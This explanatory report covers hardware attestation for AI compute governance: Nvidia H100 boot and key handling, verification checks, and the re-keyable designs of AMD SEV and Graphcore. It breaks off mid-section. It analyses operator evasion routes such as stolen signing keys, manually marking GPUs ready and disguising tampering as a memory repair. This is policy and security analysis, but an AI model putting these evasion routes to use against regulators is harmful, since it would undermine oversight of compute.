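# Hardware attestation in compute governance when deployed chips cannot be re-keyed

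## What does hardware attestation prove, and why would a regulator want it?

In hardware attestation, a computer chip sends a signed statement about itself to a remote party. The statement identifies the chip and lists the software and settings it started with. Companies that rent cloud machines already use attestation to check, before they upload private data, that the machine has started the software they expect. Compute governance, in which authorities regulate AI development through the chips and data centres it needs, would use attestation for a different purpose.

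The verifier checks the statement, and might be a regulator, a treaty body or a customer. The operator physically holds and runs the chip, and the verifier may not trust the operator at all. The vendor, such as Nvidia, designed the chip and vouches for the key the chip signs with. Much of the difficulty concerns fielded chips, the ones already sold and installed, because the vendor no longer has them.

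### Why AI chips attract regulators

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual argument for governing AI through hardware. Large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Governments can withhold advanced chips through export controls and licensing, and computation comes in countable units. None of this holds for an algorithm or a finished model, which a person can copy onto a disk. Chip production is also concentrated. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide made advanced chips.

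Some laws already depend on these properties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). But Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

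Export controls have a similar gap. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that neither exporters nor US officials can reliably tell who holds a chip once it has left the country. It describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors before shipping them to China.

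People have proposed attestation as a remedy for several of these problems, and the proposals ask rather different things of it.

The simplest use is confirming identity. A registry would record each advanced chip from the factory to its destruction and periodically request a signed reply from it. A rack of look-alikes could not produce the right signatures. This check alone would not have caught the Malaysian shipment, because a chip in China can still send a valid reply.

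A regulator would also want to know where a chip is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that Nvidia's existing attestation does not establish a machine's physical location, so a location check has to add timing. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and measures how long the signed answer takes to arrive. No signal travels faster than the speed of light, *c*, which is about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes time *t*, the chip is at most *ct*/2 away. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The operator can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it look nearer. This assumes that the signing key exists only in the chip. Anyone with a copy could answer from a computer next to the server while the chip was on another continent.

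CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) describes operating licences that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically and without which the chip would stop working. In one version, which Ansari takes from a RAND report, a chip whose licence has expired drops to 1% of its normal performance. The chip checks the licence using a public key stored on it, and the regulator uses attestation to learn whether the firmware that enforces the licence is in place.

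The most ambitious use of attestation is to verify what computation a chip ran. A developer might show how many operations a training run used, or which dataset it was trained on, without handing over the model or the data. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, lists three requirements: the developer's declarations must be accurate, the declared work must comply with the policy, and no appreciable amount of computing may go undeclared. The third is difficult to verify because a truthful report about one job gives no information about a second job running elsewhere.

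Some of these uses are closer to working than others. Ansari rates software-based location checks as near-term, needing engineering but no fundamental research, and says that attesting workloads to a standard fit for governance still requires research and development. One reason given for the lower rating was that confidential computing on graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) covered only one chip at a time. Newer hardware no longer has that limit, at least within one machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes systems that also encrypt the links between GPUs.

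### The parts inside the chip

Attestation relies on public-key signatures and hashes. A public-key signature uses two linked numbers, a secret key and a public key. The holder of the secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. Forging a signature without the secret key is impractical, and the check fails if even one character of the message changes. A hash condenses a file of any length into a short value of fixed length. Changing one bit of the file changes the value, and finding another file with the same value would take an impractical amount of computing. When a chip records the hash of a piece of code or a setting, the recorded value is called a measurement.

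When a chip powers on, it first runs its boot ROM, code built into the silicon that nobody can change after manufacture. The boot ROM loads firmware, the low-level code that sits between the silicon and ordinary programs. The vendor can replace firmware by issuing a signed update, which the chip accepts only if the signature verifies against a public key it already trusts.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a reference document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues from the body that maintains the internet's technical standards, describes how each layer of code measures the next before starting it. The measuring layer stores or signs the result so that the new layer cannot alter the record of itself. Nothing measures the bottom layer, so the verifier has to take the manufacturer's word for it. That layer is therefore part of the root of trust, the part of a chip that must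 be correct for the rest of attestation to be reliable.

The chip also needs a secret unique to it, the device identity key, which is the source of its authority to sign. Manufacturers often store this key in fuses, tiny on-chip elements that the factory writes once and nobody can restore. The chip usually signs reports with a second key, the attestation key, which is either certified by the device identity key or derived from it.

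### One exchange, step by step

The verifier first sends a nonce, a random number it has not used before. The chip puts the nonce and its measurements into a report, signs the report with the attestation key and sends it back with its certificates. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) found that each report from Nvidia's H100 contains 64 measurement records, each holding the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The verifier then runs a series of checks, which have separate entries in *GPU Claims*, the list of results that Nvidia's verification software returns.

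The nonce in the report must match the one the verifier sent. This prevents replay, where an operator saves a good report and presents it again later. Birkholz and colleagues note that a matching nonce shows only that the chip signed the report after the verifier chose the nonce. The measurements may date from the last time the chip started, so if an attacker takes over a chip an hour after a clean start, the chip can still produce a fresh report with clean values.

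The verifier checks the report's signature against the public key in the chip's attestation certificate. The report reaches the verifier through the operator's own machines, and a valid signature rules out any editing along the way.

But a valid signature shows only that some key signed the report. An operator could generate a key pair and sign a false report with it. So the verifier follows the certificate chain, the sequence of signed certificates that links the chip's key to the vendor's root key. Each certificate contains a public key and the signature of the next authority up. Some certificates come from driver software on the host, and an attacker who controls that software could send false ones. The verifier therefore discards the root certificate it receives and, as Gu and colleagues describe, uses a copy it already holds.

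The next step is to check for revocation, a published decision to stop trusting a key or certificate. Nvidia runs an online service for this, and its *API Documentation* says the service gives the status of device identity certificates in real time. The query carries its own nonce so that nobody can replay an old "good" answer after the vendor has revoked the certificate. This check excludes keys that the vendor knows are compromised, but not keys stolen without the vendor's knowledge.

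Finally, the verifier compares the measurements with its reference values, the list of measurements it accepts as good. Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* describes an Nvidia service that publishes this list for its chips as signed "golden" measurements, and the verifier also checks the list's signature and certificates. A mismatch means the chip started with altered or unknown firmware, or with settings not on the list. A match is worth less if the list is poorly maintained, because a chip running a version with a known security hole passes if that version is still listed.

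A report that passes these checks supports only the conclusion that a vendor-certified chip, whose key nobody has reported stolen, signed it after the verifier's request and had started with approved firmware and settings. The GPU's report does not describe the program that a customer later runs on it. The main processor can fill part of that gap by hosting a confidential virtual machine, whose memory it protects from the operator and whose starting state it attests. On Blackwell systems, the verifier examines the GPU's and processor's reports together, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*.

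Attestation also depends on the secret key staying secret. Gloria Z notes that anyone who has a chip's key, or can certify a new one, can in principle produce valid reports for any measurements they like, without a chip. Many customers of a commercial cloud can tolerate that risk, because the operator has a business to protect and little to gain from taking its own chips apart. Under an export control or a treaty, the operator may want to forge the reports, and it has unlimited physical access to the chip. CNAS warned in 2024 that vendors do not typically design the commercial versions of these features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Gu and colleagues likewise excluded sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe its wiring, from the threat model they examined for the H100.

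### What re-keying is, and what it is not

The natural response to a leaked key is to replace it. Re-keying a chip means replacing, after sale, either the secret key it signs with or the public key it uses to check firmware. Replacing the signing key changes how others verify the chip, while replacing the public key changes whose firmware updates the chip will accept.

NIST's *Rekey*, an entry in the glossary of the US standards institute, requires that the new key be generated "in a manner that is independent" of the old one. A separate entry, NIST's *key update*, covers the case where the new key is computed from the old one. Some chips use something in between, a versioned key, which the chip derives from a fixed secret and the firmware version. Installing an update then changes the signing key but not the secret, so a thief who has the secret can derive every later version of the key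 as well.

Several other operations sound like re-keying but do not change the chip's secret. A firmware update replaces code. Reissuing a certificate replaces the vendor's statement about a key. Red Hat's *Configuring Profiles to Enable Renewal*, a manual for certificate software, distinguishes renewal, which keeps the same key and sets a new expiry date, from re-keying, which generates a new key pair. A rule change alters what the verifier accepts, for instance by removing an old firmware version from the list, or alters the terms of a licence. Revocation withdraws trust from a key without replacing it. The difference matters in practice when a thief has copied the chip's fixed secret.

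| Operation | What it replaces | Effect on a thief who holds the chip's secret |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware update | Code on the chip | None; the thief can report the new measurements too |
| Reissued certificate | The vendor's statement about the key | None; the new certificate covers the same key |
| Rule change | Reference values or licence terms | None, once the thief adjusts the forged reports |
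| Revocation | Nothing; the verifier stops trusting the key | Forgeries fail, and so do the genuine chip's reports |
| Re-keying the signing secret, with the old key revoked | The secret itself | Forgeries fail, and the genuine chip carries on with its new key |

Only the option in the last row both shuts out the thief and keeps the chip usable, but it is also the hardest to carry out in the field. Somebody has to certify the new public key, and Birkholz and colleagues caution that without a secure chain of custody, an attacker can obtain an endorsement for a key the attacker controls. The manufacturer can supervise that step in a factory. Once the chip is in the operator's building, the vendor has to determine remotely whether the request for a new certificate comes from the chip or from the operator impersonating it. The vendor would normally use the old key to check, but can't rely on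 it because it has leaked.

Nvidia burns the H100's device identity key into fuses during manufacturing, so nobody can change it later.

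## Which parts of the scheme are fixed at manufacture, and which can change?

An H100's report depends on other layers besides the fused identity key. Nvidia can change some of them by publishing a new file, while others change only when the operator installs something. For at least one, the key the chip uses to check new firmware, outsiders do not know whether anyone can change it, because Nvidia has published little about the chip's internals.

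Much of the public detail comes from Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University, who worked on a server with eight H100s and assigned one to a confidential virtual machine. Parts of Nvidia's driver are open source, so they could add code that logged what the driver sent to the GPU. They also intercepted functions in Nvidia's verification tools to extract the certificates and reports. This let them directly observe much of what passed between the GPU and the rest of the machine.

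They could not observe the processors inside the GPU, which run closed firmware, so part of their account is inferred from patents, a white paper, a conference talk and a forum post by an Nvidia engineer. An earlier version of the work, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), described the origin of the attestation key differently, and the difference matters for re-keying.

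### From power-on to a signed report

Nvidia first burns the identity key into the chip at the factory. The key is the private half of a 384-bit elliptic-curve pair, and Nvidia keeps the public half to issue the chip's certificate.

Gu and colleagues report that only one small processor on the GPU, the Secure Processor or SEC2, can read the private key. Their account of SEC2 rests largely on Nvidia's patents. In a 2023 talk at GTC, Nvidia's conference, the speakers said that a different processor, the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), handles attestation. Gu and colleagues consider the conflict harmless because a customer has to trust both processors anyway. That is fair for a customer who only wants to know whether to believe an attestation report, but anyone who wanted the chip to sign with a different key would need to know which processor handles the key.

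When the H100 powers on, its processors start in a fixed order, which Gu and colleagues took from the forum post. If the board has an external security controller, made by Microchip, that starts first. The FSP starts next, followed by the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU, and then SEC2. The external controller and the FSP's boot ROM each check the FSP's firmware before it runs.

The researchers could follow the next step more closely because the driver on the host machine coordinates it. The driver unpacks two pieces of GSP firmware, a small first stage and a larger main program, into ordinary memory. It then sends the FSP a message with the first stage's location, a hash, a signature and a public key. The FSP copies the first stage into the GPU, checks the signature and lets it run. The first stage then loads and checks the main program. Nvidia ships this firmware with its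 drivers, so an operator who installs a new driver usually gets new GSP firmware too.

The FSP must compare the public key in that message with something it already holds, perhaps a hash of the genuine key, because the message comes from the host and an operator could otherwise sign altered firmware and send a matching public key. Gu and colleagues do not identify what the FSP holds. They could not observe SEC2's loading at all, but speculated in 2025 that the chip checks the signature with a public key in the hardware or in one-time-programmable memory. If that guess is right and holds for the other processors, Nvidia could not move deployed H100s to a new firmware-signing key unless it had put a spare key on the chip in advance.

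The GPU derives the attestation key after the early firmware has loaded, but the two papers disagree about what it derives the key from. In 2025 the researchers wrote that the chip uses measurements of certain security fuses, which are set at the factory. In the later paper, Gu and colleagues wrote that the chip mixes its fused secret with measurements of particular firmware. They could not observe the derivation because it happens inside the GPU.

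The H100 has a versioned key if it derives its attestation key from firmware measurements as well as fuses, because an update to that firmware then produces a new key from the same secret. If the chip uses only fuses, the attestation key stays the same for the chip's life unless somebody changes those fuses.

Nvidia's documentation gives some support to the later account. Its list of verification results includes a check that a firmware identifier in the certificate matches the report, which ties the certificate to particular firmware. This doesn't prove the later account, because a chip could write a firmware identifier into a certificate without using it to derive the key.

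The chip signs the attestation key's certificate with its own identity key, so if an update changes the attestation key, the chip can certify the new one itself.

### How the verifier reaches a verdict

The researchers extracted the five certificates that the verifier receives. The first is Nvidia's root certificate. Below it are certificates for the GPU model, for the provisioner (the Nvidia authority that signs individual chips' certificates), for the device identity key and for the attestation key. The GPU supplies the certificates for its own two keys, and the driver supplies the other three.

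A verifier can get the chip's identity certificate either from the chip or from Nvidia's Device Identity Service, which Nvidia describes as a publicly accessible web endpoint. Because Nvidia kept the public half of each key pair, it should be able to sign a replacement certificate for the same fused key without contacting the chip or its operator.

The verifier then checks the certificates with Nvidia's revocation service, which can give a hold as the reason for a revocation. In ordinary certificate practice, a hold is a suspension that the issuer can later lift. Nvidia could therefore suspend an H100's certificate and restore it later without changing the chip. Nvidia's software responds to a hold with a warning message.

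The verifier then reads the report, which contains the 64 measurement records and identifies the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware on the GPU board. Nvidia releases the driver and the VBIOS separately, so the verifier uses these identifiers to fetch a signed file of reference values from Nvidia for each. The records are numbered, and the verifier checks that the two files do not both give an active value for the same number. It then compares the records with the files. Nvidia's software also reports whether secure boot and debugging are enabled on the chip.

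Nvidia runs the revocation service, the reference-value service and a remote service that carries out the whole verification. A treaty body that used all of them would depend on one American company to verify chips. Nvidia also supports local verification for sites without an internet connection, but it warns that local revocation data can go stale. A site with stale data could accept a chip whose certificate Nvidia has already revoked.

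If every check succeeds, the customer can mark the GPU as ready. In full confidential mode, the driver refuses all work until the GPU is marked ready. But according to the release notes for Nvidia's trusted computing software (Nvidia, 2025), users can also set the ready flag by hand. In a commercial cloud, a customer who skips attestation puts only its own data at risk. Under a compute-governance scheme, the operator may also be the user, and could set the flag itself and run the chip without passing attestation. The regulator would notice the missing report, but the chip would keep working.

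### What each party can change

The table shows which parts of the scheme are fixed and which can still change after an H100 is sold. The entries for the firmware-verification key and the attestation key are based partly on inference.

| Layer | Who can change it after sale | Does the operator have to cooperate? | Does it take new silicon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device identity key | Nobody | Cooperation would not help | Yes |
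| Firmware-verification key | Undocumented; probably nobody | Undocumented | Probably |
| Boot ROM | Nobody | Cooperation would not help | Yes |
| Firmware | Nvidia, by signing a new version | Yes, to install it | No |
| Attestation key | Probably Nvidia, indirectly, through a firmware update | Yes, to install the update | Not for a new version of the key; yes for a key independent of the fused secret |
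| Certificates | Nvidia, except that the chip signs its own attestation certificate | No | No |
| Reference values | Nvidia; a verifier could also keep a stricter list | No | No |
| The verifier's rule | The verifier | No | No |

Certificates, reference values and the verifier's rule all work outside the chip, so Nvidia or the verifier can change them in a day. They affect only whether somebody accepts a report, so an operator that does not need its reports accepted can ignore all three.

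A firmware update can change what the chip does, as it did with confidential computing on the H100. Nvidia opened the feature to early users in July 2023 and later announced general availability for single GPUs with version 12.4 of CUDA, its programming platform. Nvidia had to write new secure firmware to support it, and the first release required VBIOS version 96.00.5E.00.01 or later. The silicon already had the hardware protections that the firmware turned on. Firmware can only use circuits that are already on the chip, so an update could not have added a missing encryption engine, for example.

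Nvidia has since raised the firmware requirement. By August 2025, according to Nvidia's release notes, an H100 needed VBIOS version 96.00.D9.00 for the same mode, along with a newer version of the verification software. Nvidia can require an update for support, and a verifier can require it for passing attestation, but neither can install it. An operator can keep a chip on old firmware if it accepts that the chip will no longer pass attestation.

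The operator can also change some settings without Nvidia. Commands from the host machine switch the GPU's confidential mode on or off, and the change takes effect when the GPU resets. A developer mode follows the same procedures as full confidential mode but with the security protections turned off. A GPU in developer mode fails attestation.

It is less clear how much else the operator can reach. Confidential mode is supposed to hide most of the GPU's control registers from the host. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading the whole register space, which took about 4.2 million reads. With the mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 still returned values. Nvidia does not document those registers, so the researchers could not tell what they do and called on Nvidia to explain why they remain exposed. The test covered only reading, so it does not show that an operator could use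 the registers to change anything.

"Key rotation" in Nvidia's release notes means replacing the temporary keys that encrypt data moving between the main processor and the GPU. It does not change the GPU's identity key. When a confidential session starts, the driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive 44 temporary keys from it. Rotating them limits how much data an eavesdropper can collect under any one key. As of August 2025, Nvidia did not support rotation on Blackwell, or in the Hopper mode that gives eight GPUs to one virtual machine. In the eight-GPU mode, customers who want new temporary keys have to shut down the virtual machine and start it again, which also leaves the identity key unchanged.

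### The HBM3 repair: a fuse change after sale

Nvidia wrote fuses on some Hopper GPUs (the H100's generation) after they had left the factory. This case shows what a verifier sees when the hardware changes.

A GPU chip reaches HBM3, the fast memory in the same package, through a set of channels, any of which can fail. A customer would normally send a faulty GPU back to Nvidia. To avoid unnecessary returns, Nvidia introduced a repair for certain Hopper GPUs that can be done before sending them back. The repair uses diagnostic software to program fuses that permanently switch off the faulty channels, and the GPU then continues to operate normally.

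The repair also changed the physical measurements checked during attestation. Older drivers did not accept the new values, so repaired GPUs could fail attestation with a measurement mismatch even without an attack. Nvidia lists five affected driver versions: 550.54.14, 550.54.15, 550.90.07, 550.90.12 and 550.113. It advised upgrading to version 550.127.05 or later, which accepts repaired GPUs.

Nvidia does not explain how the newer version does this. The verifier chooses one of its two reference files according to the driver version, so a new driver with a more permissive file would have been enough. Either way, Nvidia fixed the problem in software, and the fuses stayed as the repair had left them.

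The advisory does not suggest that Nvidia could program a new identity key in the field, even if it can program other fuses there. Fuses are write-once, so burning more of them in an existing key would corrupt it rather than turn it into a new key of Nvidia's choosing. A second key would need its own blank fuses, and the chip would need fixed circuitry or boot code designed to read them. Switching off a memory channel requires much less, because the designers only have to provide a fuse for each channel that might fail.

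The case shows that attestation can detect some changes to hardware as well as firmware. This is useful to a regulator, but an operator that had tampered with a GPU could blame the mismatch on a memory repair. Nvidia tells customers to refer their security teams to the advisory so the teams can confirm that the failure has an innocent cause.

A regulator could deal with this excuse by requiring the newer driver and then another report. A repaired GPU should now pass, while one with some other alteration should still fail. At least one version of Nvidia's remote service also returned the number of each mismatched record, with its expected and reported values. If the regulator knew which records depend on the memory channels, it could check whether anything else had changed, but the advisory does not identify those records.

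Nvidia decided that this altered hardware was acceptable, and a verifier using Nvidia's reference values would have adopted that decision automatically. This is a problem if the verifier does not fully trust Nvidia. The decision was reasonable in this case, but a treaty body would still want to know about such changes in advance and be able to refuse them.

### Ampere, Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

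The H100 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, and its design does not carry over neatly to the generations on either side.

Nvidia has authenticated the firmware on its data-centre GPUs since Volta. Over the next two generations, Turing and Ampere, it added encrypted firmware, countermeasures against fault injection (disturbing a chip electrically to make it skip a check), and firmware revocation, which lets a vendor withdraw a signed version that turns out to be unsafe. Hopper, the generation after Ampere, was the first with an on-chip root of trust and a boot process that the chip measures and attests.

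Ampere had a partial form of confidential computing, which Nvidia tried out with Microsoft in a private preview. It could keep data secret but not code, and it protected the integrity of neither. A governance scheme that depends on verifying what firmware a chip started with would therefore get much less from the Ampere chips still in use. In Nvidia's current list of verification results, the architecture check passes if the GPU is "either AMPERE or HOPPER", with no mention of Blackwell. The list is probably out of date, because the August 2025 release notes give the version of the same verification software that Blackwell needs.

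On Hopper, a customer could at first assign only one GPU to each confidential virtual machine. Nvidia later added an eight-GPU mode, which encrypts traffic between the GPUs and the main processor but not traffic among the GPUs. Gu and colleagues report that Nvidia left the links among the GPUs unencrypted for performance reasons and planned to encrypt them in Blackwell.

In August 2025, confidential mode on Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell GPU, still allowed only one GPU per virtual machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, from August 2026, describes multi-GPU systems with encrypted links. One Blackwell model, the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition, also encrypts traffic to its memory, which sits outside the GPU package. Hopper leaves its memory unencrypted, because Nvidia considers memory inside the package safe from everyday physical attack tools.

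Blackwell may also start up differently. Gu and colleagues infer from the driver's code that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell, a job that the FSP does on Hopper. They read this as Nvidia moving early security functions into SEC2. So even with a complete map of the H100's boot process, a verifier would not know which parts of a Blackwell chip it has to trust.

Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, extends attestation from single GPUs to whole racks. Nvidia says it provides "the first rack-scale trusted execution environment", a protected area covering all the processors in a rack. The main product, the Vera Rubin NVL72, combines 72 GPUs with 36 CPUs, and Nvidia advertises confidential computing across all of them. The abstract of a June talk at the CC Summit (2026), a confidential computing conference, describes the problem of attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and network switches as one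 system. It also mentions out-of-band attestation, in which the verifier reaches a device through a separate management channel rather than through the machine that uses it.

Out-of-band attestation could help a regulator because the report would no longer pass through the operator's main software, but it would not help with a stolen key. These descriptions of Rubin explain how much hardware an attestation covers, but not how each GPU stores its identity key or whether anyone can replace it. For Blackwell, the August 2025 release notes list supported modes, minimum firmware versions and known faults, but contain nothing about identity keys.

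### Where public evidence on key replacement runs out

The evidence that nobody can replace the H100's identity key is that Nvidia says it burns the key into fuses and the researchers describe the key as immutable. Nvidia has not published a map of the fuses, so outsiders cannot rule out that the chip has blank fuses for a second key and boot code that can use them. There is no sign that it does, and a governance scheme should not count on it. Whether the firmware-verification key can be replaced is less certain still, because even its location is a guess.

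An owner of an H100 could test, without Nvidia's help, whether the chip uses its GSP firmware to derive its attestation key. The owner would save the attestation certificate, install a release with different GSP firmware, fetch the certificate again and compare the two public keys. If the attestation key changed but the device identity key did not, the H100 has a versioned key, as the later of the two papers implies. If the attestation key stayed the same, the chip does not use that firmware in the derivation. Gu and colleagues ran two driver versions in their tests but do not report making this comparison.

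No similar test would work for the identity key, because an outsider who never sees the key change learns only that nobody has changed it so far. Outsiders could find out whether it can be changed only if Nvidia published the fuse layout and the boot code that reads it, or let an inspector examine them.

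## How do chips that can be re-keyed differ?

An H100 keeps its factory identity key. Other chips can change their signing key after sale, and designers have found four ways to do this. In the first two, the chip computes its key from a fixed secret combined with either the firmware's version number or a hash of the firmware. In the third, someone sends the chip a new key or certificate. In the fourth, the owner writes a secret into the chip after delivery.

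These designs differ mainly in what a thief must have copied for the theft to survive a change of key.

### Keys that follow the firmware version

AMD's EPYC server processors can host confidential virtual machines, and a small security processor on the chip handles the keys. In the first version of this feature, which AMD introduced in 2017, each chip computed a single endorsement key from a 32-byte secret in its fuses. Nothing else in the calculation varied, so the key stayed the same for the life of the chip.

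*Insecure Until Proven Updated* (2019) describes how researchers extracted such a key through flaws in the security processor's firmware. A cloud provider with the key could pass attestation for a machine that did not encrypt its memory. The key could come from a different machine, as long as that machine had an AMD processor with the feature.

AMD fixed the flaws with new firmware, but an operator could reinstall the old firmware, which still had a valid AMD signature, and extract the key. Any copy of the key made before the update also remained valid, because the updated chip kept using the same key.

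AMD told the researchers that it could also revoke the root key behind its firmware signatures and make these processors check firmware with an alternative key. Replacing that key may be impossible on an H100. But stolen endorsement keys would still have worked after the change, and a remote customer could not have confirmed that a chip was running firmware signed with the new key.

*Insecure Until Proven Updated* proposed mixing the firmware's version numbers into the key calculation, so that repaired firmware would sign with a key the flawed firmware never had. AMD's later processors do something similar. In the AMD slides *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, Powell (2022) dates SEV-SNP, the newer generation of AMD's SEV feature, to the third-generation EPYC chips of 2021.

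AMD could not have added the same protection to older chips with an ordinary update, because the calculation has to start in the boot ROM, which must hide the fixed secret from all later code.

### A five-version chain

AMD's versioned key relies on a hash being easy to compute and impractical to reverse. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe the calculation for the third-generation chips, known as Milan. The chip hashes its fused secret, then hashes the result, and so on. Each value in this chain is a seed for one firmware version. The chain starts with the newest possible version and works backwards, so seeds for older firmware have been hashed more times.

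A real chip allows for many versions. With only five, the chain would look like this:

| Firmware version | Its seed | Times the chip hashes the fused secret | Can version 3 firmware compute this version's key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Seed 5, the fused secret itself | 0 | No |
| 4 | Seed 4 = hash of seed 5 | 1 | No |
| 3 | Seed 3 = hash of seed 4 | 2 | Yes |
| 2 | Seed 2 = hash of seed 3 | 3 | Yes |
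| 1 | Seed 1 = hash of seed 2 | 4 | Yes |

Suppose the chip starts with version 3 installed. The boot ROM reads the fused secret and hashes it twice to reach seed 3. It then puts a row of zeros in front of seed 3, hashes that, and gives the result to the firmware as the basis for its signing key. It also gives the firmware seed 2 so that the firmware can compute older keys. The zeros ensure that the value used to derive the current signing key differs from seed 2. Finally, the boot ROM erases seeds 5 and 4 and locks the fused secret so that later code cannot read it.

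An attacker who takes control of the version 3 firmware gets the version 3 key and seed 2, which is enough to compute the keys for versions 2 and 1. To sign as version 4, the attacker would need seed 4, which they could get from seed 2 only by reversing the hash.

The vendor then fixes the flaw and releases version 4. An updated chip hashes its secret only once to derive a key the attacker has never seen. The vendor certifies that key, and the verifier stops accepting reports from older versions. The attacker's forgeries now fail, but the genuine chip can still attest. An operator gains nothing by reinstalling version 3, because the boot ROM would then provide only the version 3 key and older seeds.

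This repair works only while the fused secret stays secret, and researchers have since extracted it from Milan chips.

The chain also limits how many times the vendor can do this. After version 5, the chip in the example has no newer seeds left. Shen and Qin say the real version numbers range from 0 to 255. That should be plenty, because AMD only needs to raise a number when it wants verifiers to reject older firmware.

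### Why AMD lets new firmware sign with old keys

AMD deliberately lets new firmware compute old keys to make updates easier. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain that after an update, a chip can keep signing with the previous version's key until the new certificate is available. The attestation report therefore lists the running version separately from the version whose key signed the report. A verifier needs to apply its minimum version requirement to the signing key's version, because that is the version the signature proves.

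Asad and colleagues also write that an attacker who knows the key for one version cannot compute the key for any other. This is true of the finished signing key, but firmware also contains seeds, and an attacker who takes those can compute older keys. That matters little if verifiers reject old versions, but a verifier that still accepts version 2 gets no protection from an update that only fixed version 3.

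Real AMD chips track several version numbers. Powell lists four, for the security processor's bootloader, its operating system, the firmware that manages confidential virtual machines, and the main processor's microcode. Each has its own chain, and the result of one chain is the starting point for the next.

As *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021) explains, someone with an old seed for an early component can therefore compute valid keys for version 255 of the components after it. According to the paper, this is not a vulnerability, because the attestation report still shows the old version number for the early component, which has more privileges than the later ones and could have leaked their secrets anyway. But a verifier has to set a minimum for all four version numbers, because a high microcode number doesn't show that the microcode is current if the bootloader is out of date.

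The arrangement also gives AMD a lot of power. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), AMD generates each certificate on request and does not store it. Customers can request certificates for firmware AMD has not yet released, so they can upgrade without waiting.

The permitted version numbers for a Milan chip allow about 537 million combinations, each with its own key. AMD is unlikely to have calculated all those public keys in the factory. It almost certainly keeps a secret for each chip that lets it compute any of that chip's keys, so AMD, or an intruder in its key service, could sign as any chip. Nvidia, by contrast, needs only the public half of an H100's identity key to issue the chip's certificate.

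### Keys that follow the firmware's hash

The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a standard from the industry body Trusted Computing Group, uses a hash of the firmware in place of a version number. The chip combines its secret with the hash to produce a new secret, from which it computes its keys. Changing even one byte of the firmware therefore changes the keys.

The British chip company Graphcore and Microsoft used this approach in an experimental security system for Graphcore's GC200 AI processor, described in *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022). A separate security chip on the board holds the secret. When it first starts, this chip generates the secret from a hardware source of randomness and stores it in flash memory that later code cannot read. Graphcore never learns the secret.

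Every time the security chip starts, it goes through the following steps:

1. The first bootloader, which nobody can change, loads a second bootloader, checks Graphcore's signature on it and hashes it.
2. The first bootloader computes one value from the device secret alone, and another from the device secret and the hash. It passes on both values and erases its own copy of the secret.
3. The second bootloader turns the first value into a *card identity key*, which stays the same for the life of the card. It turns the second value into a *platform identity key*, which changes whenever the second bootloader does.
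4. The second bootloader combines the second value with a hash of the main firmware to make the attestation key, and signs a certificate for it with the platform key. It then erases the other secrets and hands the attestation key to the main firmware.

Under this design, Graphcore would certify the card and platform keys during manufacturing. If it later updated only the main firmware, the attestation key would change and the platform key would certify the new one. Graphcore's own certificates would remain valid.

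An update to the second bootloader is harder to handle because it changes the platform key, so the certificate Graphcore issued for the old key no longer applies. Graphcore cannot compute the new key because it does not know the device secret. Instead, the card identity key signs a certificate for the new platform key, and Graphcore publishes a separate certificate that lists the old and new firmware measurements. A verifier can then follow the signatures from Graphcore to the card identity key, the new platform key and the attestation key, and use the published measurements to check that Graphcore approved the update.

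In AMD's chain, new firmware can compute old keys, whereas with DICE, no firmware version can compute another version's keys. But DICE keys also have no order, so a verifier needs a list of the firmware hashes it accepts and cannot just set a minimum version number.

The card identity key is the weak point of Graphcore's design because the second bootloader can use it. A malicious second bootloader could certify a false platform key for any firmware measurement, and an attacker who copied the card key could keep doing this after every later update. AMD's chain handles this kind of attack better, because someone who breaks an old AMD bootloader gets only the keys for that version and earlier ones.

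Vaswani and colleagues rely on the signature check to keep malicious bootloaders off the card. They also suggest a stronger variant, in which the first bootloader computes the card and platform keys itself, but this would put more code where nobody can fix it. The 2019 proposal for AMD's chips involved the same trade-off. Its designers wanted only the boot ROM to see the fixed secret, but warned that it had to stay simple because any mistake in it would be permanent.

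The Graphcore system was a prototype on a development board. Its security chip was separate from the AI processor, so someone with physical access could attack the connection between them. The public key for checking firmware was part of the first bootloader, so Graphcore apparently could not have replaced that key either.

The H100 may resemble this design, if Gu and colleagues' later account of its attestation key is correct. If so, an update would shut out a thief who had copied only the attestation key, but not one who had copied the identity key, which serves the same purpose as Graphcore's card key.

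### Keys and certificates loaded after sale

A vendor can also send a key to a chip that is already in a data centre. AMD does this for cloud companies that do not want customers to know which physical chip they are using. A report signed with the chip's own key would reveal this, because that key's certificate identifies the chip.

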